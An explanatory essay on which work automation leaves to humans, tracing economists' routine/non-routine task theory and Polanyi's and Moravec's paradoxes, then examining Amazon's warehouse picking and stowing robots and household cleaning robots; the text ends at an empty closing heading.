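# Which work automation leaves to humans: creative and expert work, and awkward manual work

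## Why economists expected creative work and awkward manual work to stay human

Economists have long tried to predict which work automation will leave to people. An influential answer, which took shape in the early 2000s, was that computers would take over work that follows fixed rules, much of it in middle-paid office and factory jobs. People would keep two kinds of work that seem to have little in common: creative and expert work near the top of the pay scale, and physical work in untidy places, such as cleaning, near the bottom.

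In *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that tasks calling for flexibility, judgement and common sense were among the hardest to automate. He gave one creative example and one manual one, "developing a hypothesis or organizing a closet". He added that computers were often less sophisticated at such tasks than preschool children.

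One theory could cover both creative work and awkward manual work because it sorted work by whether anybody could write out the instructions, rather than by difficulty, schooling or prestige. A conventional computer program needs explicit rules, but a scientist cannot list the steps that lead to a promising idea, and a person clearing a cupboard cannot state the rule for keeping the winter boots and discarding the half-broken umbrella.

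### Tasks, jobs and the meaning of "routine"

The theory goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), in which Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed a "machine's-eye" view of work as a series of tasks. A task is a unit of work that produces something, such as a moved object, a finished calculation or a corrected discrepancy. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine can take over some of them and leave the rest. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, but as Autor and colleagues pointed out, they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting money.

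To explain which tasks a computer can do, the economists compared it to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard. The loom works quickly and without error, but it can do only what the cards prescribe. In their view, computers have the same strength and the same limit. They used this comparison to define routine and non-routine tasks, a distinction that later arguments rely on. A routine task is one that a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, such as moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. A non-routine task is one whose rules nobody can state fully enough to program. Their 2003 examples were driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque.

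Autor calls tasks routine "not because they are mundane but because they can be fully codified". By this definition, the punch-card machines at Los Alamos did routine work when they calculated the physics of explosions for the first nuclear warheads. Tidying a stranger's living room is nonroutine work, even if the cleaner finds it boring.

Autor and colleagues then combined this distinction with a second one, between manual tasks and tasks that involve thinking or dealing with people. They made a prediction for each of the four resulting groups.

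| | Routine tasks | Non-routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Analytic and interactive** | Record-keeping; calculation; repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's. *Prediction: substantial substitution* | Forming and testing hypotheses; medical diagnosis; legal writing; persuading and selling; managing others. *Prediction: strong complementarities* |
| **Manual** | Picking or sorting; repetitive assembly. *Prediction: substantial substitution* | Janitorial services; truck driving. *Prediction: limited opportunities for substitution or complementarity* |

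A machine substitutes for workers when it does their task, and complements them when it makes their remaining tasks more valuable. A quick and thorough search of the literature, for example, makes a lawyer's reasoning worth more. Computers help the scientists and lawyers in the right-hand column but do little for the janitors and truck drivers there, whose work stays human mainly because computers are of little use in it. Autor and colleagues built a formal model of the economy on the first three groups and left non-routine manual work largely outside it.

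If "routine" means "a machine can do it by following rules", then the statement that rule-following machines take over routine tasks is true by definition and is not a forecast. The forecast comes from classifying particular tasks, such as picking as routine and truck driving as nonroutine, and expecting them to stay in those categories. Picking did not stay in the routine category. By 2014 Autor was writing that no cost-effective robot could replace the people who pick goods in online retailers' warehouses, because the job required too much dexterity and object recognition. Picking at a fixed station is evidently a different task from picking from a shelf of thousands of different goods.

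Autor and colleagues also treated the boundary as provisional. They wrote that driving and handwriting required visual and motor abilities that "cannot at present" be reduced to programmable rules, and that creative and problem-solving tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". In a footnote, they mentioned pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, but set it aside because it had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. That was a fair description of the preceding decades, but the theory was most vulnerable to progress in this kind of software.

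### Tacit knowledge

Autor and colleagues drew on Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British philosopher, to account for why people easily do some tasks they cannot explain. Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but cannot put into words. His example was driving, a skill that instruction in the theory of the motor car cannot replace. He argued that we cannot put such skills into words because we attend to the whole, such as the road or the tune, and rely on many details without attending to them. If we turn our attention to the details, our performance tends to break down. Watching an expert's separate movements may help a trainee, but knowing a list of them is not the same as having the skill.

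Engineers cannot write a program to imitate a process that neither they nor anyone else explicitly understands, a limit that Autor named "Polanyi's paradox". His examples include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis about something poorly understood.

The last item comes from science, where Polanyi thought discovery was tacit in its early stages, even though science is supposed to be the most explicit of activities. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, an introduction on the education website infed, describes his view that exploration relies on informed guesses, hunches and imaginings, which can't always be stated as propositions. Finding a hypothesis worth testing doesn't follow written rules, though the test itself may. It depends on what later writers call taste or creative judgement, which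 means deciding what is worth making or asking and which of several results is good.

### Moravec's paradox

Robotics researchers had observed something similar. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines can easily do some reasoning that people find hard, but have difficulty with the perception and movement that people find easy. In chess, for example, picking up a piece turned out to be harder for a robot than choosing the move.

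Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, moving and avoiding danger for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left few descendants. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. People are therefore so good at the old skills that they do not notice any effort. Reasoning feels hard because people are bad at it, so how hard it feels is a poor guide to how hard it is in itself.

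Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, roughly estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million regions of the image ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A robot's vision program needs a few hundred instructions for each, so a computer would have to run more than a billion instructions a second to match the retina. Scaling this up by weight to a whole brain, which he called "a risky extrapolation", gave about 100 trillion instructions a second, around a million times what the personal computers of 1999 could manage. Arithmetic had hidden this gap, because people use billions of neurons to work out one digit a second, and almost any machine is faster.

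Moravec reached a conclusion about manual work similar to Autor's. If computers automated only the handling of information, then construction, repair, cleaning and transport "will remain in human hands". But he expected this to be temporary. He thought that two or three more decades of progress at the 1990s pace would close the gap in computing power, and that robots capable of almost any simple chore might arrive by 2010. They did not, and in 2014 Autor observed that no robot was yet nearly as adaptable as a technician replacing a broken windscreen.

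Autor noted that computer scientists often used Moravec's name for what he called Polanyi's paradox. He preferred Polanyi's because it explains both why logic and arithmetic are easy to automate and why movement, common sense, intuition and creativity are hard. People invented logic and arithmetic for formal problems, so the rules were explicit from the start and a programmer only had to copy them. The other abilities evolved, so somebody would have to reverse-engineer them before programming a computer to do the same.

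The choice of name matters for the hypothesis because Moravec's and Autor's explanations lead to different predictions about work in mathematics and the sciences. On Moravec's view, abstract thought is intrinsically easy and merely new to us, so machines should take over much of a scientist's work well before they can sort a wardrobe. Autor's view implies that a scientist's best moves are as tacit as a cleaner's, so both kinds of work should resist automation for about as long.

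In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) doubts that the paradox is a finding at all. Testing it would mean drawing a sample of tasks, rating how difficult each is for people and for machines, and plotting the two ratings. Nobody has done this, and the examples in circulation are not a fair sample. Thousands of tasks, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, are easy for both, and nobody finds them worth discussing. Many others, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, are hard for both, and serious researchers mostly leave them alone. With both groups excluded, the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to fit the paradox.

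He also rejects the evolutionary story. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed worlds, such as stacking blocks, where every rule was known in advance. Reasoning about open-ended matters needs common sense, which the paradox classes as hard for machines. The paradox also has a poor record as a forecast. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until performance jumped in 2012 and 2013 with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning before Moravec's book appeared.

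The point about selection seems right, and it also applies to paid work. Employers have little reason to pay people for tasks that machines already do cheaply, and nobody can sell a service that neither people nor machines can perform. The work people still do will therefore tend to look easy for people and hard for machines, whether or not a general law explains the pattern. Particular instances can still be true, and robots did struggle with chess pieces, but each instance needs checking separately. A task's long evolutionary history is weak evidence about whether machines will be able to do it next year. Narayanan suggests dividing reasoning tasks instead by whether a machine can get fast and accurate feedback on its attempts, as it can in chess but not with a legal argument.

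### Two ways round the missing rules

Engineers had not simply waited for someone to put tacit knowledge into words. Autor distinguished two ways in which they got round it.

The first is environmental control, which means simplifying a machine's surroundings so that the machine needs less flexibility. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon recognised this method in 1960, and Autor and colleagues cited him in 2003. Robots fit windscreens in car factories, where every car arrives in the same position with the same clean frame. Cars themselves depend on the method, since they can barely operate off smooth paved ground, and societies have levelled and surfaced vast areas of land for them. Autor saw the same method in Amazon's Kiva warehouses, where robots carry whole shelves to human pickers, and in Google's early self-driving car, which relied on maps that engineers had prepared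 by hand.

Environmental control is consistent with the theory, because engineers remove the need for a tacit skill rather than teach it to the machine. But it changes the forecast for manual work, because a manual job's safety from automation then depends on how far someone can rearrange the place where it happens. A warehouse owner can rebuild the warehouse to suit robots, but few households will rebuild their kitchen for one.

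The second way is machine learning, in which a program works out its own rule from examples. Autor used chairs to explain it. A programmer following the older method lists the features of a chair, such as legs, arms, a seat and a back. But many chairs lack one of these, and if the programmer makes the back optional, tables start to count as chairs. Any schoolchild can identify chairs better than this, without being able to say how. With machine learning, nobody has to define a chair. Engineers collect a great many pictures that people have already labelled, and in a stage called training, an algorithm estimates which features make the label "chair" more or less likely. The program then applies those estimates to new pictures.

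In 2014 Autor found the results uneven. IBM's Watson had beaten champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but had also answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. He also reported a deeper doubt, that a program that identifies chairs by their appearance may never grasp that they are made for sitting on. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, and ruling it out requires some thought about the human body. Some researchers therefore suspected that such systems would be right on average but wrong about the exceptions that matter most.

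Yet even a partial success does serious damage to the original argument. That argument had two premises. Computers can do only what someone has spelled out in rules, and for some tasks nobody can spell out the rules. Environmental control accepts both premises and changes the task. Machine learning discards the first. People are as unable as ever to explain how they know a chair, or a good sentence, and it no longer settles anything, since the program never asked for the explanation. (Nor does it supply one. Autor remarked on the irony that programmers cannot find out from a trained system why it decides as it does.)

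If tacitness no longer decides which tasks stay human, the obvious candidates are the supply of examples and the means of telling a good result from a bad one. By that standard, forming a hypothesis could be automated without organising a closet, or the reverse. Written arguments are plentiful, but hardly anyone records how they sort a closet. But published papers seldom include the ideas their authors dropped, so there is less of a record of scientific judgement than of what it produces.

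### How the claim lived on

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, quoted the 2003 sentence about city traffic and scrawled cheques. They replied that engineers could by then automate many tasks of both kinds, and that the 2003 model "will not hold" for the twenty-first century. They argued that, given enough data, machines could in principle do almost any task except those that ran into one of three engineering bottlenecks.

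The first bottleneck was perception and manipulation. Robots had trouble identifying objects in cluttered places such as homes. They handled irregular objects unreliably, often could not recover after dropping something, and lacked hands with the softness and touch of human ones. The second bottleneck was creative intelligence. Frey and Osborne argued that a program can easily produce novelty, but that it is hard to state "our creative values sufficiently clearly" to encode them, especially because those values change over time and vary between cultures. The third was social intelligence, which covers negotiation, persuasion and care. These depend on reading emotions and on common sense that people find hard to put into words.

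They then worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They extended these judgements to 702 occupations using nine measures from a US government database, including finger dexterity, cramped work space, originality and persuasion. They thought tasks inside the bottlenecks were unlikely to be automated within "the next decade or two".

Frey and Osborne set out to replace Autor's theory, but they arrived at the same two kinds of work that are hard to automate, creative and manual, and added work that needs social skill. Their case for creative work still relies on the old premise that a task can't be automated if nobody can state its rules, although they had just argued that data can stand in for explicit rules. If a program can learn from examples what people call a chair, it might also learn from examples what people call a good joke. They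 also remarked that tastes differ, but that is a stronger reason to expect disagreement over what a program produces than to expect it to produce nothing creative. They were less sure that manual work was safe than their list suggests, since they expected cheaper and better robots gradually to replace labour in many low-wage service jobs.

Much of that caution disappeared as the claim spread. 80,000 Hours' 2015 careers guide, *Which careers are most likely to be automated?*, said that "chefs and plumbers have nothing to fear just yet" and that artists and academics were probably safe for a while. Todd (2019), in *The Jobs Robots Can't Do (At Least Not Yet)*, reported Frey's view that the argument about the three bottlenecks still held six years on. The examples included surgery, event planning and writing poetry. In March 2021, 80,000 Hours added a pointer to newer research predicting that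 AI would affect high-skilled jobs most.

The consulting firm McKinsey found the same pattern and expressed it in percentages. In *These Are the Jobs Least Likely to Go to Robots*, Manyika, Chui and Miremadi (2016) examined more than 2,000 work activities across the US economy and estimated how much of each the technology of the time could automate.

| Activity | Share that 2016 technology could automate |
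|---|---|
| Managing and developing people | 9% |
| Applying expertise to decisions, planning or creative work | 18% |
| Dealing with customers, suppliers and others | 20% |
| Physical work in predictable settings | more than 75% |

Physical work in unpredictable settings was also hard to automate. Manyika and colleagues gave an example much like Autor's: making hotel beds, which is hard because guests throw the pillows anywhere and leave clothes on the covers. They also placed writing software and promotional copy in the hardest groups of activities. Overall, machines could do 45 percent of the activities that people are paid for, but could fully take over only about 5 percent of occupations. These figures describe 2016 and are not a forecast. Manyika and colleagues also warned that feasibility is only the first condition for automation, since a restaurant may keep a cook on $10 an hour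 because a robot costs more, and a patient waking from surgery may want a human nurse.

Ten years later the creative half of the claim survives in a narrower form. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, sorts work by how structured it is and by what the human contributes. For advertising copy, graphic design, film editing and music, Ravindran and colleagues expect AI to draft and generate variants while the human "retains authorship, taste, and final judgment". This leaves people mainly with choosing, whereas the 2003 table gave them the whole task. They call their examples illustrative and present no measurements to support what they expect about taste. They give three separate reasons why a person may stay in charge: customers value the human part, the law or the consequences of an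 error require someone to be responsible, or the machine is not yet good enough. Economists gave only the last of these reasons in 2003.

The Indian framework does not reserve awkward manual work for humans as a general rule. Ravindran and colleagues classify entering manholes as non-routine work that requires a lot of judgement, but they give it high priority for automation, whatever the cost, because it is dangerous. Robots already clean sewers in Chennai, and some of the sanitation workers have retrained to operate them.

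## Warehouse picking

Economists classed picking as routine in 2003, but in 2014 Autor judged that no robot could do it. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because picking involves both an instruction and a physical act. A computer can easily issue a simple instruction such as "take one tube of toothpaste out of this compartment and put it in that box." Carrying it out is harder, because an online retailer's shelf may hold toothpaste, books, cables, bottles and clothing in soft bags, pressed together, and nobody can write down how a hand gets one item out without dragging the rest along.

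In a warehouse that stocks almost everything, only the instruction to pick an item is routine. Engineers spent years automating the work around grasping items before they could attempt to automate the grasping itself.

### Robots that carry the shelves

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts robotics company, for about $775 million, according to an analysis on the technology site btw.media. Kiva's system brought shelves to the pickers, who in a conventional warehouse walked, ran and climbed among the shelves to collect goods.

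In the warehouse system Autor described, "only workers handle merchandise; robots only move shelves". A robot like a go-kart drives under a freestanding rack, lifts it slightly off the floor, carries it somewhere else and sets it down. A central program directs both the robots and the people. When goods arrive, it sends empty shelves to the loading area and directs a worker to the exact place for each item. When a customer orders something, it sends the right shelves to queue in front of a picker, and a laser pointer marks the item to take. The picker boxes and labels the item, then drops the parcel down a chute.

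This is environmental control, which splits the job. Robots can move uniform racks across a level floor because that task follows rules. A person still grasps the items but no longer has to walk. The split also made picking robots more practical. Once every shelf comes to the same spot, engineers can bolt a robot arm to the floor there instead of building one that roams the aisles.

According to Amazon, its Hercules robots find mobile shelves, which it calls "pods", and bring them to employees, who pick items from them. Stroh (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*, reported that the robots were still in use in Kent that August. Even the transport needs human help. A 2019 MIT project with Amazon, summarised by btw.media, dealt with fallen products, spills, dirty floor markers and broken-down robots. To reach a stranded robot safely, staff may have to close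 off a much larger area around it, which blocks traffic and leaves pickers waiting.

Warehouse robot arms mostly pick up parcels that somebody has already packed. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*, a 2023 paper from Amazon Robotics, put the number at up to 6 million a day. A parcel has a label and a definite shape, and the arm can lift it off the top of a pile.

### The steps of a pick

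Loose goods on a shelf are much harder for robots to pick, and Amazon held contests to get researchers to work on the problem. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the first contest, in which each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve items from a Kiva shelf. In the last contest, in 2017, the winning robot succeeded with 72 percent of its grasps and spent about 30 seconds on each attempt. The teams could study half of the objects well in advance and had 45 minutes to study the other half.

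*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a robot station that Amazon ran on real customer orders in one warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. The paper shows how much a human picker does without noticing. Items are stored in pods, which are canvas shelves about 2.5 metres tall, divided into bins that typically hold two to eight items. Elastic bands across each opening and a raised lip along the bottom keep items from falling out in transit, but they also get in a robot's way. One arm therefore hooks the bands and pulls them up, with a force of up to 70 newtons, before a second arm reaches in.

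The software then has to find the item. It divides the camera image into separate objects and compares each one with photographs of the products that the inventory lists for that bin. It cannot rely on a detailed model of every product, because one building stocks millions of products and the range keeps changing. Engineers trained it on pictures from different cameras to rate pictures of the same product as similar and pictures of different products as dissimilar. It can still confuse black earbuds with white ones in otherwise identical packaging.

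The second arm holds things with a suction cup, so it needs a surface flat enough to seal against. The software builds a three-dimensional model of the bin and generates about 1,000 possible grips for each object, at different places and angles. It discards those that would make the arm hit something or touch a neighbouring item. It then gives priority to grips near the object's centre, because an off-centre pull can twist the object and break the seal.

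Next the arm has to extract the item without disturbing the others. It moves the item to the middle of the bin, away from a metal bar at the side, lifts it over the lip and pulls it out. Because the arm pulls sideways, gravity does not hold the neighbouring items back as it does when an arm lifts a parcel from a heap, and friction can drag them out too. Items also fall as soon as they clear the shelf. Amazon's engineers considered adding fingers to the tool or refining its movements, but instead put a small moving conveyor under the bin to catch whatever came out.

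The station has to detect problems during the pull. A pressure sensor shows whether the suction is holding, and a camera on the arm tracks every object in the bin ten times a second. If the item slips, the software works out a grip for its new position and the arm tries again, up to three more times. If a neighbouring item starts to slide out, the arm puts the items back. Park and colleagues calculated that 86 percent of attempts would have succeeded without these corrections, compared with the 91 percent that succeeded with them. Conveyors then carry the item to another arm, which measures it, looks for free space in one of six boxes and puts it in.

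The engineers broke one fluent movement into stages and solved each by whatever method worked, without having to discover the rules that a human hand follows. The recognition software learned from more than 200,000 pictures in which people had outlined the objects. Engineers wrote the criteria for scoring grips, and the conveyor made a delicate movement unnecessary. The station needed both machine learning and environmental control, which Autor had presented as alternatives.

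### What touch adds

The picking station is part of Vulcan, a larger system that Amazon introduced in Dortmund in May 2025 as its first robot with a sense of touch. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, said that when earlier industrial robots met an unexpected obstacle, they would either make an emergency stop or smash through it. They often could not detect that they had hit anything.

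Touch matters most in stowing, the reverse of picking. The robot has to fit a new item into an already crowded bin. Amazon compares the stowing tool to a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener. The ruler pushes the bin's contents aside, and two paddles grip the new item and feed it in with small belts. Force sensors measure how hard the tool is pushing and gripping, so it can stop before it does damage. Contact also provides information that camera images don't. According to btw.media, estimates from images alone understated the free space in a bin by 36 millimetres on average.

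*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500,000 stows by robots in a working warehouse. According to btw.media, the robots averaged 224 items an hour in March 2025, while people on the same floor averaged 243. Amazon examined 100,000 attempts closely and found that more than 85 percent succeeded. In some of the failures, a book folded against its neighbours or the paddles crushed a light box.

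In Spokane, Washington, and in Hamburg, Amazon gave its Vulcan robot the top rows of the pods, about eight feet up, which people need a stepladder to reach. Vulcan also handles items just above the floor, while people work on the rows in between, where they don't have to climb or crouch. Amazon says Vulcan can pick and stow about 75 percent of item types, and the robot can signal for a person when it cannot move something. The division of work therefore depends on which shelves are slow and tiring for people, as well as on which objects the robot can handle.

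### What happened to 6,561 requests

Between January and March 2025, the warehouse's software assigned 6,561 picks to the trial station. The station tried to extract an item 5,157 times and succeeded 4,690 times. Park and colleagues report this as a 90.9 percent success rate for extraction attempts, but the successes were only 71.5 percent of the picks assigned. The table, calculated from their figures, shows what happened to the remaining picks.

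| Outcome | Requests | Share of all assigned |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | 41 | 0.6% |
| Software found no safe way to open the bands | 24 | 0.4% |
| Robot tried to open the bands and failed | 93 | 1.4% |
| Bands open, but software found no acceptable way to pick the item | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Robot tried to extract the item and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Successful pick | 4,690 | 71.5% |

Most of the gap comes from picks the robot never tried. The most common reason was that every possible grip risked a collision, often because the item had only a narrow edge facing forward. In other cases the item lay under or behind something else, or the software could not identify it with enough confidence.

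The 71.5 percent figure also overstates what the robot can do, because Amazon had already removed many of the hard cases. Cameras elsewhere in the warehouse photograph the bins, and before software assigns a pick to the station, it checks whether it can identify the item, whether anything blocks the item, whether there is room to move it out, and whether suction will hold it. Before Amazon introduced this check, planning failed for more than 60 percent of requests. The check is also a kind of environmental control, but it simplifies the robot's workload rather than changing the building.

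Park and colleagues say that the system handles "up to 80%" of customer requests. If that is the share that passes the check, the robot would complete about 57 percent of all requests, leaving the rest to people. In the small trial, the station worked about six hours each weekday and received just over 12,000 requests in six months, or roughly 15 an hour. Early breakdowns lowered that average, and Amazon added a second picking unit only in February, so the average is a poor measure of how fast the arms can move. But the trial doesn't show whether the station could keep up with a busy human picker all day.

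### Why a failed pick costs little

A machine that leaves more than a quarter of its work undone can still be useful in a warehouse, unlike in many other settings, because most of its failures there do little harm. When the software finds no acceptable grip, the station cancels the attempt and releases the pod. The warehouse system then sends the request to a station with a human picker, so the customer still gets the item. Amazon loses a little time at the station and has to move the pod again, which can add to congestion on the floor.

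Of the 1,871 requests that the robot did not complete, 1,404 ended before the suction arm tried to take anything. About two thirds of the failed extractions were misses that left the item in its bin. The more serious failures made work for people. The robot pulled out more than one item in 121 cases, dropped something outside the conveyor in 20, took the wrong item in 16 and damaged an item in 7. Together these were about 2.5 percent of assigned requests. A robot can keep that share low by skipping doubtful picks, as long as skipping them creates little extra work.

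Without human pickers, more than a quarter of the requests would have gone unfilled, even after Amazon had screened out the most difficult ones. Having people fill the requests a robot can't lets a company start using the robot long before it is as reliable as a worker, and also gives the company a reason to keep some of its workers.

### Blue Jay and the Mercedes-Benz trial

Amazon's Blue Jay shows that a robot able to handle the goods may still fail as a product. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced it in October 2025 as a set of coordinated arms that combined three robotic stations into one. It could pick, stow and consolidate about 75 percent of the types of item Amazon stores, and Amazon was already testing it in South Carolina. Amazon had developed it in just over a year, compared with three or more years for earlier systems, and expected it to become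 a core technology for its same-day delivery sites.

Amazon stopped using its Blue Jay warehouse robot at the end of January 2026, according to heise online's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service*. *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months* (Sen, 2026), citing Business Insider, listed high costs, complicated manufacturing and problems putting the system into use. Unnamed sources in TechSpot's *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut* added that Amazon had designed Blue Jay for warehouses built as one tightly integrated structure, which left little room to rearrange the hardware. Amazon told reporters that Blue Jay had been a prototype and that later robots would use its technology. Its earlier announcements had not made clear that Blue Jay was a prototype, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*.

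These second-hand reasons concern money and the building, and none of them is that the arms could not grip things. Controlling the environment makes a robot's task easier but ties the robot to that environment, so a company that changes its plans for the building may lose the robot too.

Google DeepMind has taken the opposite approach and put a general-purpose robot in an existing workplace. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial of the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and packed them into containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5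 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time.

Google DeepMind's figure of 96 percent is higher than Vulcan's 90.9 percent, but it is for an easier set of objects. Brackets are rigid, and a car line uses a limited range of them, whereas Amazon's bins hold millions of products, many of them soft. Google DeepMind called the work a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. It is therefore unclear whether 96 percent is a share of all the parts the robot should have picked or only of those it tried to pick. In Amazon's trial, these two measures differed by almost 20 percentage points.

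The more important result may be that little of the robot was specific to the job. Amazon's station has five arms, several purpose-built tools and many hand-written procedures. Park and colleagues expect that approach to become less efficient as the remaining failures grow rarer and more varied, and they have begun testing movements that a model learns from simulated practice. In early tests, the learned movements matched the hand-written ones and could recover from near-failures, such as when the arm was picking from the bottom of a stack. But engineers can often repair a faulty rule directly, whereas they have to retrain a learned model without making it worse at what it already does well.

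### How much people still handle

Amazon now has roughly as many robots as employees. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, estimated in November 2026 that the company had well over a million robots, perhaps 1.5 million, and about as many employees. Amazon's 2025 annual report gives more than 1.5 million full-time and part-time staff, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). That total covers the whole company, including office staff as well as warehouse workers. Most of the robots move shelves, carts or parcels, so the comparison doesn't show how many workers they have replaced.

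Amazon is still hiring. Hale (2026), in *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*, reported record seasonal recruitment in October. The company's longer-term plans may be different. In 2025 the New York Times described internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid more than 600,000 US hires by 2033. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view and not its overall hiring strategy. Both reports can be accurate, because a company with growing sales can hire more people each year and still need far fewer than it would have without robots.

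*Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that staff now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting at a warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots move goods, sort parcels and shift carts. For those who still pick, the effects are mixed. A 2025 study in the *ILR Review*, cited by IT之家, found 40 percent fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77 percent more minor injuries of the kind that repetitive movement causes. In online posts that the researchers analysed, workers described the robotic sites as easier on the body but more mentally draining, because the pace was faster and the movements more repetitive. Kiva's robots had removed the walking, which had also given workers a break from grasping.

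Amazon has not published the share of items that people still pick by hand. It says robots play a role in 75 percent of customer orders, but that includes orders where a robot only brought the shelf and a person did the rest. The number of newer machines is a better guide. When Amazon introduced Vulcan in 2025, its pilot in Spokane had six stowing robots, with another 30 planned there and a larger deployment in Germany. That is very few in a fleet of a million robots, and unless Amazon has greatly expanded Vulcan since then, people still take most of the loose goods off its fabric shelves.

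## House cleaning

A warehouse robot repeats one kind of movement at shelves its owner designed, and a person at another station takes over when it fails. A cleaning robot has to do dozens of different tasks in rooms that somebody else arranged, where it may break a glass if it makes a mistake. Economists who expected awkward manual work to stay human had work like this in mind. The closet in Autor's example would be only a small part of a thorough clean.

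In 2026, some people in San Francisco could book a humanoid robot to clean their homes. At Tau Robotics, the better documented of two such services, a person controlled each robot remotely. Because a human did the controlling, the service helps show whether the obstacle to automated cleaning may be the robot's body or its ability to control that body.

### The tasks in a clean

Tidying means finding things, deciding where each one goes and carrying it there. In *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a demonstration by the Californian robot maker Figure, a humanoid stepped sideways between a coffee table and a sofa while handling objects. Current AI models can make some of the decisions, such as putting socks in the laundry basket. Deciding what to throw away is harder, because an envelope that looks empty may hold a tax form, and whether to keep a cracked mug depends on its owner. A human cleaner learns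 a household's preferences by asking or by making mistakes.

Wiping and scrubbing require the right amount of force. Too little leaves dried sauce on the hob, and too much scratches the surface or knocks over whatever stands on it. That amount changes as the dirt comes off and is hard to judge with a camera.

Laundry is difficult for robots because cloth has no fixed shape. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel bends unpredictably and has no single correct place to grip, so a small slip of a finger can bunch it up. A duvet is wider than a robot's reach, so the robot has to walk round the bed, often through a narrow gap beside a wall. Some robots cannot reach an upstairs bedroom. Tau's cannot walk upstairs, its chief executive, Alexander Koch, said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

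In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked at what robots had done without human control. The table gives their findings on four household tasks as of February 2026.

| Task | What makes it hard | What robots had done on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a bedroom and making the bed | Scattered objects, narrow gaps, large sheets | Every part of the task, including in homes new to the robot, but often not at the first try |
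| Folding laundry | Soft items that change shape | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Force, food residue, small cutlery, appliances | Loading a dishwasher, wiping counters and cleaning a greasy pan, but never a whole kitchen |
| Taking out the rubbish | Thin bags, doors, lifts | Carrying a bag out of a building, but not lifting it from an indoor bin or tying it |

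Rivière and Denain judged that robots did only the first two tasks reasonably well, even in the laboratory. Nobody had tested whether the kitchen robots could handle both fresh and dried-on food, or both empty and nearly full dishwashers.

### Why a home cannot be rearranged for the robot

A household that rebuilt its kitchen for a robot would have to recover the cost from a few hours of cleaning a week, and would have to live with a kitchen designed for a robot. Homes also keep changing, and Rivière and Denain point out that nobody wants to retrain a robot after buying new pans or a different duvet.

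In homes, controlling the environment has worked where engineers could enclose it in a box. Washing machines and dishwashers clean things in a closed space with a known shape, while a person does the awkward manual work of loading and unloading. Dalvi (2025), in *Why AI Can't Do Your Laundry*, observes that the remaining work is mostly moving clothes or dishes to the right place and pressing a few buttons. Robot vacuums work on the floor, the one surface that is nearly the same everywhere, and manufacturers shipped tens of millions of them in 2025.

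Chores are much easier for robots when the objects are all alike, as in commercial laundries. Rivière and Denain report that a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run, with 99.4 percent success and no human help. DYNA's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. A family's washing includes inside-out T-shirts, which robots from another company took about twenty times as long as a person to fold.

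### How small errors add up

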